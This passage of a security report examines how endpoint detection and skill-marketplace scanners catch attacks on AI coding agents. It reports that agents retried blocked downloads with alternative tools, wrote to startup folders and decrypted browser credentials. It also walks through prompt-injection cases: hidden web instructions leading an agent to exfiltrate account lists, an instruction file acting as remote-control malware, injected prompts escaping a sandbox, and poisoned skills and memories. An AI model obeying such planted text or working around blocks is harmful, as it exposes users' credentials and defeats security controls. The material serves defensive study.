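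There is some evidence that access to the text helps. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what an agent was asked to do and what the operating system records. They argue that a tool that monitors only the system cannot tell an agent writing a script to analyse data from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Their program, AgentSight, uses eBPF on Linux to copy the messages between the agent and the model where the encryption library has them in readable form. It also records processes, files and connections, then links each model response to the events that follow it, using parent processes, timing and matching details such as file names. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

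Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent that had to download and build a program. The program's README led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged, with high confidence, a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal. The sensor data alone recorded the theft but did not include the goal needed for that comparison.

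This was a single demonstration that did not measure false alarms, and the attack was relatively easy to recognise. Sending a list of user accounts elsewhere has nothing to do with building a program, and the malicious text arrived during the session that AgentSight was recording. A false memory saved weeks earlier and written as a plausible fact would give the second model much less evidence of an attack. *ADR* (2026), which presents Uber's detection system for agents, also reports that EDR has good visibility of files, processes and connections but does not capture the reasons for actions.

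### When starting a shell is normal

A coding agent starts shells, downloads packages and edits settings as part of its normal operation, so the rule that catches Word starting PowerShell would trigger constantly if a vendor applied it to agents.

Vendors of agent security often make stronger claims. Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* argues that a web request that steals credentials is identical, at the process level, to one that fetches documentation. Both may start the same download program from the same shell, but EDR also records the command line and the destination, which will usually differ. EDR can act on the request if the command names a file of private keys or the server is already known to belong to an attacker. Zenity's example covers only the hardest case to detect, and the company sells the kind of monitoring it says is missing.

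Elastic also considers an agent's activity indistinguishable to a sensor from the developer's own, because it happens under the developer's account and in programs the developer started. Holmwood's results suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for Claude Code, since he could trace commands to it through their parent processes. Commands from an agent built into an editor are harder to separate from the developer's, because the developer's own terminal may have the same ancestor process. In either case, a process tree can help establish that an agent ran a command, but not whether the user or a poisoned memory caused it.

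Harmless agents also do things that defenders have long treated as warning signs. *Your AI Agent Is Indistinguishable From Malware*, a vendor's blog post from 2026, describes a session of about 16,000 events in which an agent wrote a script to a temporary folder, made it executable and ran it within three milliseconds. None of the skills involved contained malware. Sophos recorded an agent that tried a second download tool after a security rule had blocked the first, as a human intruder might.

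Even a small error rate produces many false alarms because there is so much activity to check. Elastic's hooks logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in about two months, or roughly 200 per machine per day. A product has many rules, and a single rule that wrongly fired on one event in 10,000 would have produced about 1,300 false alarms in that time, or more than 20 a day.

CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) is a candid account of how this affects the people who write detections. It concerns SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through 19 malicious npm packages and that the security company Socket disclosed in February 2026. The worm steals credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. It also registers its own tool server in the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other AI tools, and the server's accompanying text instructs the assistant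 to collect keys and hand them over.

CrowdStrike's engineers investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours as possible grounds for detection:

| Outcome | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Reliable enough to alert customers | 2 |
| Some signal, used silently for analysis | 7 |
| No workable detection | 5 |

In the five failures, legitimate developer tools and automated build systems produced the same telemetry as the worm. The worm copies and publishes code with standard commands that run thousands of times a day in a busy build environment, and its search for AI tools looks like a routine health check. The sensor could record these actions, so the problem was mostly with the detection rules, which had nothing in the record to distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

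Process lineage was still useful, however. The detections that worked combined a parent process, here Node.js, with a file action or command that has few legitimate uses. CrowdStrike sells EDR and has little reason to understate its success, which makes the figure of two out of 14 more believable. A skill that consists only of instructions would probably produce fewer distinctive events than the worm, which runs its own code.

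Delays also make detection harder. On developers' computers, the worm waits 48 to 96 hours before most of its activity, and CrowdStrike warns that the record of the original installation may be gone by then. Poisoned memory can stay inactive much longer. In the MemoryDojo experiments, some entries still influenced the agent more than 30 sessions after the attack. An EDR product may therefore delete its record of the write to the memory file before the entry has any effect.

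### Why behaviour alone cannot separate agents

Perhaps a cleverer rule about behaviour would succeed where process lineage fails. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, offer an argument about the limits of such rules, and a small test of it. They were trying to find agents that employees use without permission, a problem known as shadow AI. They describe what a sensor can observe about a running program p as a pair:

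x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

A detector that uses only behaviour, such as the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections, can't distinguish programs that behave alike but differ in identity, such as the name of the software or of the service it contacts. Suppose a script that asks a language model for commands behaves the same way as an ordinary automation script that contacts a package registry. The detector must flag both or neither, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the harmless script.

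For the test, Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents and ran them on a Windows workstation with nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads used exactly the same scripts as agents but connected them to services without a language model. Canale and Soulis compared two simple behavioural rules with their own tool, Agent Detector. The narrower rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants. The broader rule applied the same conditions to all programs. Agent Detector also identifies the remote service.

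| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents. Both rules flagged all three twins and npm install, the ordinary command for adding a JavaScript package. On the workstation, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged the editor VS Code and the Windows desktop program Explorer.

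The figures reflect the conditions of this test more than real-world performance. Canale and Soulis corrected Agent Detector after seeing it fail on some of the test cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when the remote service is easiest to identify. Two of the 12 agents were detected in only three of five runs. Precision also depends on how many twins the test includes. The rules were much cruder than those in a commercial EDR product. Canale and Soulis accept that finer behavioural features, such as the delay between a model's response and the next command, might distinguish real agents from real automation.

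The paper's remedy, adding identity to behaviour, works for finding agents but doesn't help with poisoned memory. In the two sessions in which an agent published a fix, the behaviour was the same, and so were the identities of the harness, the model provider and GitHub. In the paper's notation, x(A) = x(B), so any detector that works from x has to treat the sessions alike. To tell them apart, it would also need the text in the context window. Some attacks do change x. A poisoned memory that makes the agent send data to an unfamiliar server changes identity (ι), and one that makes it run unusual commands changes behaviour (β).

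### A remote-controlled agent without a program

Turner's *Brainworm* (2026) draws the broadest conclusion, that most existing defences, including EDR, are "irrelevant" to malware written in natural language. Turner built a demonstration to support the claim and published the post in March for Origin, Holmwood's employer.

Conventional remote-control malware is a program that repeatedly contacts the attacker's server, collects a task, carries it out and returns the result. Brainworm is a written description of that loop in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. When a session starts, the harness loads the file and the agent follows the description using its ordinary tools. The agent registers with the server, then hands incoming tasks to additional agent sessions in the background while the user's session continues. Turner used Brainworm to run a simple command and to survey the devices on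 the local network. The disk contained no malicious program or script, so a scanner looking for one would have found nothing.

Turner describes Brainworm as "loud, visible" and says Claude's safety training catches it in some situations. A user watching the screen could see the agent register and carry out its tasks. Turner placed the instruction file by hand, because the demonstration covered persistence and remote control but not how an attacker would get in. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI load a project's instruction file only after the user marks the project as trusted. Turner expects attackers to develop quieter versions.

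The demonstration shows that an attacker no longer needs to install a program on a computer to control it remotely, which is a narrower claim than Turner's. The agent still has to contact a server repeatedly, and surveying the local network involves many connections to other machines. EDR records events from both, and both resemble activity that existing behavioural rules are designed to detect. Turner reports no test against an EDR product, so the post doesn't establish whether one would have raised an alert.

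Turner is more persuasive about the difficulty of monitoring the instruction files themselves. If Notepad changes such a file, the edit may come from the user, from Notepad's built-in AI assistant, or from an attacker who has influenced that assistant. The name of the program is not enough to tell which. A later section covers ways to protect these files.

### Memory beyond the sensor's reach

The points so far apply to memory stored on the computer with the sensor. ChatGPT and similar services keep memory on their own servers, so the AI Recommendation Poisoning described earlier leaves at most a record of an opened link on the user's computer. If the assistant then acts through a connected service, such as by sending an email from an online mailbox, that action creates no process event there either. No endpoint detection rule can fix this, because the sensor records neither the change to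 memory nor the action.

When an agent's memory is in a remote vector database, the harness on the laptop sends a query and receives the stored notes through an encrypted connection. The sensor misses the contents, but it can still record any commands the agent then runs. Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave even less on the laptop. Canale and Soulis excluded such agents, for example GitHub's cloud coding agent, from their study for this reason. A company can still monitor them, but only through the cloud service.

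A sensor can also miss an agent running in a virtual machine on the same laptop. Canale and Soulis ran one inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Neither Agent Detector nor any of the simpler rules they tried could detect it from Windows, because its processes and connections existed only inside the virtual machine. A sensor installed in the Linux system might have detected them, so the blind spot depends on where a company puts its sensors. The usual advice to run agents in a sandbox therefore involves a tradeoff, because a virtual machine limits the damage a hijacked agent can do but also hides the agent's commands from a sensor outside.

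## What can endpoint detection still catch?

Turner's claim that endpoint detection is irrelevant to attacks written in plain language holds only while the attack stays within the conversation, and most attackers want something outside it. To steal the passwords saved in a browser, an agent has to open the browser's files and get the operating system to decrypt the passwords. To install a program, it has to write the program to disk and start it. To keep that program running after a restart, it usually has to register it in a location the operating system checks at startup. EDR vendors have had rules for all of these steps for years, and they apply whether a person, a script or an agent performs the step.

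These steps matter for most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, because those skills deliver ordinary malware. Persistence inside the agent, through a memory file or a hook, is harder to catch. But a hook that downloads and runs code starts a process in every session, and the sensor can record that process.

### Attacks stopped or traced at the process

On 24 March 2026, Claude Code was running on a company's Mac with its permission prompts switched off. During normal work, it updated LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for sending requests to language models, to a version that attackers had released with the maintainer's stolen credentials. SentinelOne, which sells EDR, reports that its sensor killed the malicious process as Python began to decode and run hidden code. The malware's later stages would have collected cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, then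 installed a service that contacted the attackers every 50 minutes.

The sensor had no signature for the package. It detected the process from its behaviour, using events from Apple's Endpoint Security Framework, so detection didn't depend on whether an agent had installed the package. If a skill's setup step had fetched the same package, it would have started the same process. The vendor reported this success in a post promoting the product, so the case can't show how often such attacks get through.

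Seven months later, SentinelOne's chief product officer, Chris Corde, said of tools inside agent platforms that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*). This is compatible with the earlier account if Corde meant what happens inside the agent before it starts another program. It is harder to reconcile if "flying blind" means that an ordinary sensor is useless, because in March one apparently stopped an attack that an agent had let in.

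ThreatBook's *How a Malicious Plugin Turned OpenClaw Into a Credential Stealer* describes a case that began with an obfuscated command in a skill's prerequisites section. The command fetched a program that ran from a temporary folder, displayed an imitation of the macOS password window, used a built-in macOS tool to check the password the user typed, and sent it to the attacker. ThreatBook's EDR product traced the download back to the OpenClaw process and reconstructed every later step.

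All of this took under two minutes. ThreatBook writes that its product detected and captured the attack, but does not say that the product blocked it, and the sequence ThreatBook reconstructed includes the theft. This result differs from SentinelOne's, but an alert at that point is still valuable, because the user can change the password and the company can look for the same skill on other machines.

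### A week of blocked agents

If behavioural rules apply to agents, they should also fire when an agent does something suspicious for a legitimate reason. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of records from June 2026 from the behavioural engine of the company's Windows endpoint product. Sophos took the rules that blocked something an AI agent had started and grouped them by the attacker's aim each was written to detect. It counted machines instead of events, so one agent repeating the same command all day would not distort the totals.

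Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocking hits, and execution, which covers suspicious ways of running code, made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a protection mode that blocks programs with a poor or unknown reputation. Those programs were just rare, and Sophos found none that appeared malicious.

The percentages describe what agents did when a rule blocked them, not how often rules blocked them. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines, which may have been small. Counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 would produce exactly these three shares, although larger totals would fit too. Sophos calls the data a short first pass and says that what counts as normal activity has not yet changed much.

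The most common credential rule fires when a process uses Windows' Data Protection API to decrypt credentials stored by the browser. It accounted for 42.6% of the hits in that group. One trigger was GStack, a popular pack of skills for coding agents. Its browsing skill connects the agent to a browser to carry out tasks on websites, and in doing so starts PowerShell to decrypt the saved browser data. Sophos saw this under Claude Code and judged it "almost certainly benign", because the agent was automating a browser session. But a password thief would decrypt the same data in much the same way, and Sophos thought the rule was right to fire.

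In another case, Claude Code closed the running browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the credentials held by Windows. Sophos says the last command alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. Claude Code was again running with its permission prompts off.

OpenAI's Codex tried to install Python by downloading the genuine installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files and that attackers often misuse for this purpose. A rule blocked the download. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that attackers often misuse to download files, and a second rule blocked that. Defenders have traditionally taken repeated attempts like these as a sign that a person is at the keyboard, since a simple malicious script would have stopped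 at the first failure.

The hardest case to judge involved Cursor, an AI code editor. It tried to use PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would have run each time the user signed in. A persistence rule blocked the write. The file's name suggested an application called EZConvert, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

Besides the blocking rules, Sophos has silent rules that only record activity worth tracking. The breakdown of hits was different for these rules, with 38.5% concerning ways of avoiding detection and 34.0% concerning the kind of communication attackers use to control a machine. Ordinary agents contribute to these hits by making network calls, starting other programs and writing unusual command lines.

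These rules clearly can detect agents, but in most of the cases Sophos describes, they stopped an agent from doing something its user probably wanted. Blocking credential theft may be correct even then, because a browser's saved passwords should be protected from careless agents as well as hijacked ones. Alerts are more of a problem, since somebody has to decide whether each one is worth investigating.

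### One malicious session in 10,000

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These are invented figures, and fairly generous ones for the detector. On an average day:

- True alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

That is about 100 false alarms a day, or 111 for each true one. The chance that any given alarm is real comes from dividing the true alarms by all alarms:

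P(malicious | alarm) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

In this example, therefore, 99% of the detector's alarms are false, even though it correctly classifies 99% of harmless sessions. Canale and Soulis estimate that each false positive takes an analyst a few minutes. At five minutes each, the false alarms here would take one analyst more than eight hours, a full working day.

| Detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | False alarms per true one |
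|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 100 | 111 |
| Catches every attack | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 11 |

Catching more attacks barely improves the ratio of false alarms to true ones, while flagging fewer harmless sessions improves it tenfold. The ratio also gets worse as attacks get rarer. With one malicious session a month instead of one a day, the company would get over 3,000 false alarms for each true one.

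A company could combine two detectors and investigate only the sessions that both flag. If their errors were independent, two detectors with the rates above would leave about one false alarm a day and still catch 81% of attacks. But when detectors monitor agents, their errors will often not be independent. For example, Codex set off two different download rules within ten minutes because of a single harmless habit, trying another tool when one failed.

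Figures from working security teams look at least as lopsided as the example. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, of which some 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. Of the AI-related alerts, 94.1% were noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a detection. Another 5.8% were genuine risks without an attacker, such as an agent that copied every secret in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file to read one token. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts.

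None of those attacks was a compromise caused by a company's own agent. Most were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait. This is somewhat reassuring, but the review started from alerts, so it would have missed any hijacked agent that didn't trigger a rule. It can measure the share of alerts that were false but not how many attacks went undetected.

How useful the existing rules are depends largely on what a company wants to find. They produced several thousand noisy alerts for each real attack, but about 16 for each attack or genuine risk. Even if a security team never finds an attacker, the alerts can help it learn which agents have their permission prompts off or have opened a tunnel to the public internet.

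Severity labels did little to help sort the alerts. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all critical alerts. It fired on a Windows tool for unpacking files, which a developer's coding agent was using to set up a command shell. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware alert at several companies.

AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) reports similar pressure on its threat hunters, because agents trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as people do on the computers the hunters monitor. A lead is a reason to investigate and is not necessarily an attack. CrowdStrike published the figure in July to promote its new product for monitoring agents, and did not say how many of the leads mattered.

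### What exceptions let through

Analysts who get this many false alarms will add exceptions. The simplest exception stops a rule from firing on anything that Claude Code or Cursor starts. This removes the false alarms, but it also exempts commands that come from a poisoned memory or a malicious skill, because those run through the same program.

In the example above, suppose an exception removes 90% of the false alarms and half of the true ones. The company now gets ten false alarms and 0.45 true ones a day, so the number of false alarms per true one falls from 111 to 22. The analysts' queue is much better, but they can't tell from it that the detector now misses 55% of attacks instead of 10%.

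According to The Hacker News (2026), which reported on Sophos's data, it is better to treat the two largest groups of alerts differently. Defenders can make exceptions for execution alerts, such as those from an agent retrying a download, and limit them by the parent process, the agent's working folder, or the reputation of the download site. Limiting exceptions by site reputation seems the most useful against a hijacked agent, because a site's reputation doesn't depend on which agent contacts it. A skill that fetches malware from an unknown server would still trigger the rule.

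Detection rules that protect stored credentials should stay on for agents too. Decrypting a browser's passwords exposes them no matter who requested it, and few coding tasks require it. A company that enforces these rules will sometimes block a legitimate tool, as Sophos's product did with the GStack browsing skill. That seems acceptable, since the user can sign in by hand or approve a method with narrower access.

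Vendors can also improve a rule without adding exemptions. One Sophos rule, more than five years old, looked for a way of formatting text in PowerShell commands that malware authors used to lightly disguise them. Agents write PowerShell in a similar style and triggered false positives, so Sophos tightened the rule to reduce them.

Some noisy alerts also reveal real risks. Fishbein found that agents launched with permission prompts disabled were both the main real risk and the largest single source of false positives. They often set off a detection for ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades the user to run a harmful command. Only 37% of those alerts were benign, compared with 77 to 99% for the noisiest detections of agent activity. Silencing that detection would therefore hide the real risk along with the false positives. The Hacker News instead suggests using centrally managed settings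 to block the mode in which Claude Code skips its permission prompts.

### When text becomes ordinary code

Some prompt injections lead to the kind of attack endpoint detection was designed for, because a flaw in the agent's software turns text from the model into a running program. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) explained two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Both were already public and patched.

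One flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python version, in a filter for the in-memory vector store, a simple vector database. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the problem with an agent that finds hotels:

1. A user asks for hotels in Paris, and the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city.
2. The tool inserts that word into a short Python expression that checks whether a record's city matches.
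3. Python evaluates the expression to narrow down the records, and the store then compares embeddings.

The tool accepted whatever the model supplied as the city, so an attacker who could influence the agent's input could get the model to supply code, which Python would run. Semantic Kernel checked the finished expression against a list of forbidden names, but Python has many ways to reach the same function, and the researchers found one that the list did not cover. A single prompt was enough to open the calculator on the computer running the agent. The attack did not involve a poisoned entry in the store, because the weakness was in how the tool built its search.

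This flaw is very similar to SQL injection and has a similar remedy. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package accepts only expressions made of approved parts, such as comparisons and arithmetic. An injected prompt may still mislead the model, but the city the model supplies no longer runs as code. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the patch to 10 February. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), an advisory from 19 February, rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10. In a March entry, Microsoft (2026) listed the flaw as not exploited, rated exploitation unlikely, and advised against using the in-memory store in production.

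The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs an agent's Python code in an isolated container in the cloud, with helper functions that move files between the container and the host computer. In the .NET version, a developer accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call. The function did not check where it saved files on the host. Injected instructions could make the agent write a malicious script inside the container and then download it into the host's Windows startup folder. The script would run the next time the user signed in.

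Semantic Kernel 1.71.0 for .NET removes the function from the model's tools and checks the destination when a developer's own code calls it. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), dates from 6 February. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a similar chain in AutoGen Studio, through which a web page could cause code to run on the host. Developers fixed it before any PyPI release included the affected part.

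Either Semantic Kernel attack leaves evidence in the operating system's records. Microsoft tells companies that ran a vulnerable version to search their endpoint telemetry for suspicious child processes, outbound connections and startup entries created by the agent's host process. Process lineage is more informative here than with a coding agent because a hotel finder has no everyday reason to start a command shell. A rule like the one for Word and PowerShell can therefore work again. The write to the startup folder is also the kind of action that Sophos's rule blocked when Cursor attempted it, although neither Microsoft nor Sophos reports testing such a rule against this flaw.

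The search works only if the records still exist. Microsoft's sample queries look back 30 days, but the patches had been available since February. A company that upgraded promptly and read the post in May would have to search much older telemetry to find out whether anyone had attacked it before the upgrade.

### Which attacks leave a trace

The most useful way to sort attacks is by how far they get into the operating system and how unusual their actions are there. An attack may change type as it develops. For example, a skill can begin with written instructions and end by installing a password stealer, at which point the sensor may catch it. The vendors' reports don't include detection rates for each type, so the likely results below are judgements based on individual cases.

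| Attack | What a standard sensor can record | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program bundled with the skill | The file, the process it starts and its connections | A good chance of detection, especially for known malware | The math-calculator skill, whose script opens a reverse shell |
| A program fetched from elsewhere | The download, the new file and the process | Little or no warning from the skill's text, but a good chance once the program arrives or runs | The Yahoo Finance skill: antivirus engines at VirusTotal passed the package but flagged the macOS program |
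| Commands through the agent's own tools | Commands, file changes and connections, if they happen on that computer | Often blocked when they touch stored passwords or startup settings; otherwise hard to tell from normal work | Decrypting browser data is conspicuous, while publishing private code with git looks routine |
| Changed advice with no system action | At most, an earlier change to a skill or memory file | The harmful answer produces no event to detect | The skill that makes an agent report zero malaria cases in Nigeria |

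## Do marketplace scanners stop malicious skills?

A marketplace can examine a skill and reject it before anyone installs it. This can prevent even attacks that give an endpoint sensor nothing to detect, such as the skill that makes an agent report false malaria figures. Marketplace scanners stop many crude attacks, but they miss some malicious skills and flag so many harmless ones that users have good reason to ignore the warnings.

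### What the marketplaces check

ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, began checking every skill with VirusTotal in February 2026. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* describes the process. ClawHub computed a hash of each uploaded skill and looked it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal had not analysed the same files before, ClawHub uploaded them and a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read them. According to VirusTotal, the model started with SKILL.md and then read any scripts or other files that SKILL.md referred to. ClawHub approved skills that the model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and might miss a well-hidden prompt injection.

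ClawHub now uses VirusTotal's result as one piece of evidence among several, and its own audit system, ClawScan, makes the final decision. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc et al.) describes how ClawScan worked at the end of May. It received results from VirusTotal, a set of pattern-matching rules, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that checks what a skill's instructions and permissions would let an agent do. A language model then weighed these results along with the skill's origin and history. ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent.

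OpenClaw says an audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested powers and contents fit together as a user would expect. A skill can therefore pass even if it needs passwords or runs commands, as long as the reason is clear. Users see one of five labels: Pass, Review, Warn, Malicious or Pending. OpenClaw tells users not to install a skill labelled Malicious, but says one labelled Review may still be legitimate.

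The registry skills.sh shows results from three outside scanners, made by Gen, Socket and Snyk. Skills Directory, a smaller index, reports using more than 50 detection rules.

### Matching, reading and running

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill that shows why scanners use different methods. Its SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle and gives an upload address, and a script sends the bundle there. Together the files steal the credentials, although each looks reasonable by itself.

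Matching the files against known malware and suspicious patterns takes the fewest resources. VirusTotal passes them to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, which would find nothing if this skill were new. Pattern rules might detect that it reads credentials and sends data out, but many legitimate tools do both.

A language model can read all three files and check whether a troubleshooting tool has any reason to send cloud credentials anywhere, which makes it better at judging purpose. However, the attacker wrote the text it reads, and a plausible explanation can mislead it.

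A scanner can also run the skill in a sandbox with fake credentials, as Liu and colleagues did. If the credentials leave the machine, that is direct evidence of theft. This test works only if the agent gets as far as uploading them, and it is slow. Koc and colleagues consider it the most accurate method but hard to use across a whole registry. None of the three scanners they studied fully observes what a skill does when it runs.

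### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. It found five that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two skills claimed to help with the trading site TradingView but led Mac users to password-stealing malware. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, the campaign that had prompted ClawHub to start scanning, though with a new server and a different program. ClawHub had given one a Pass and the other no verdict. This is the least excusable miss, because more than 300 skills had already used the method.

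The third skill also delivered a Mac password stealer, in a form designed to get past scanners. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed the skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it.

The other two made money from the agent's own work. One, money-radar, gave financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy tokens at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell them to the public after the launch.

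OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June, so the study describes an earlier version of its screening. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its results cannot provide a miss rate. Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products as protection against these threats.

The two financial skills also show how hard it is to decide what a scanner should block. Neither needed to install malware. Whether money-radar is malicious depends on what users knew about the commissions, and a scanner that blocked every skill with commission links would block many ordinary shopping tools.

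### How well detectors perform

Researchers usually report a detector's precision, which is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and its recall, which is the share of malicious skills it flags. Both depend heavily on the test sample.

Wang and colleagues' detector, MalSkills, lists the sensitive operations in all of a skill's files and connects those that handle the same data. A language model then assesses the connected operations together. MalSkills had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 on a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills.

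They then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those, 262 were in registries that already scanned their skills: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on skills.sh. The registries had not yet confirmed the reports when the paper appeared, but this is the best evidence that scanners already in use miss many malicious skills.

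MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills in the test but only about 0.15% in the registries. Its precision still fell from 0.95 to 0.65 because malicious skills are much rarer in the registries. The 220 false alarms there made up about 35% of the skills it flagged.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes Locate-and-Judge, a detector designed to make scanning skills with a language model cheaper. A small model processes the whole skill, and the software measures how much attention (the weight a model gives to each piece of its input) each passage receives. A stronger model then reads only the five passages that received the most attention. This method is based on the idea that an instruction has to attract a model's attention to influence it. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost an estimated $34, compared with about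 $76 for having the stronger model read everything.

Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They found 131 malicious skills, 27 false alarms and 80 tools for security testing, and could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 0.83 is calculated from only the malicious skills and the false alarms. Confirmed malicious skills made up 36% of all the skills reviewed. In laboratory tests, the version they deployed found only about half of 21 malicious skills but raised no false alarms.

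*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillLite, a scanner for organisations that don't want to send their files to an outside AI service. Fixed rules pick out suspicious behaviour in a skill's files, and a small model running locally compares it with the skill's stated purpose. Recall was 0.87 and 0.96 on two large benchmarks, but dropped to 0.74 on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed in real registries. Most of SkillLite's errors on that set were malicious skills whose behaviour seemed to fit their stated purpose.

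### Running the skill before anyone installs it

The sandbox detector SkillDetonate, presented in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), doesn't ask a model whether a skill is malicious. It has an agent use the skill in a container and judges what happens:

1. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one holding SSH keys, the sandbox supplies a numbered marker instead of the real contents.
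2. Software in the Linux kernel records which processes read and write which files, so SkillDetonate can follow the marked data even after a program has encoded it.
3. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data goes to a server outside an approved list. It also flags a skill that writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

On a benchmark of 600 skills, SkillDetonate detected 97% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Without the markers, it still detected 96% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones, because many harmless skills open a sensitive file or contact a server. It detected 87% of 622 real malicious skills from Guo and colleagues' collection of 703. The researchers left out the other 81 because they could not reproduce the harmful behaviour in a Linux sandbox.

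Disguised skills often pass static scanners, whereas SkillDetonate detected disguised and undisguised copies at similar rates.

Most of its misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. A user's agent might also have refused, but it might have complied if it used a different model or received a differently worded request. Some skills did nothing because the attacker's server was offline or the sandbox lacked an account they needed. A skill might also hide its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox, as some ordinary malware does.

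SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds to test a skill, so testing ClawHub's roughly 64,000 skills one at a time would take almost four months. A registry could run many tests in parallel and, after the first full pass, check only new releases.

A registry can also combine the methods. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gave a language model each skill together with its pattern matches and sandbox records. Their sandbox skips dangerous steps and records that the skill requested them. On a test set of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, the full system caught 68 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. Adding the sandbox records raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.70 to 0.85, and adding the pattern matches raised it to 0.89.

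| Detector | Method | Test sample | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | Rules and a language model | 100 malicious, 100 harmless | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Locate-and-Judge | A language model reads five passages | 21 malicious, 120 harmless | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| SkillLite | Rules and a small language model | 157 real malicious, 299 harmless | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | Rules, sandbox and a language model | 80 malicious, 60 harmless | 0.93 | 0.85 |
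| SkillDetonate, benchmark | Sandbox | 450 malicious, 150 harmless | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SkillDetonate, real samples | Sandbox | 622 malicious | – | 0.87 |

SkillDetonate's precision of 0.99 depends on a sample that was three-quarters malicious, and it would be much lower in a real registry. If one in 400 of ClawHub's 64,000 skills were malicious, there would be 160 malicious skills. At the detection and false-alarm rates above, SkillDetonate would catch about 140 of them and wrongly flag nearly 1,280 harmless skills, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

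### One scanner, very different scores

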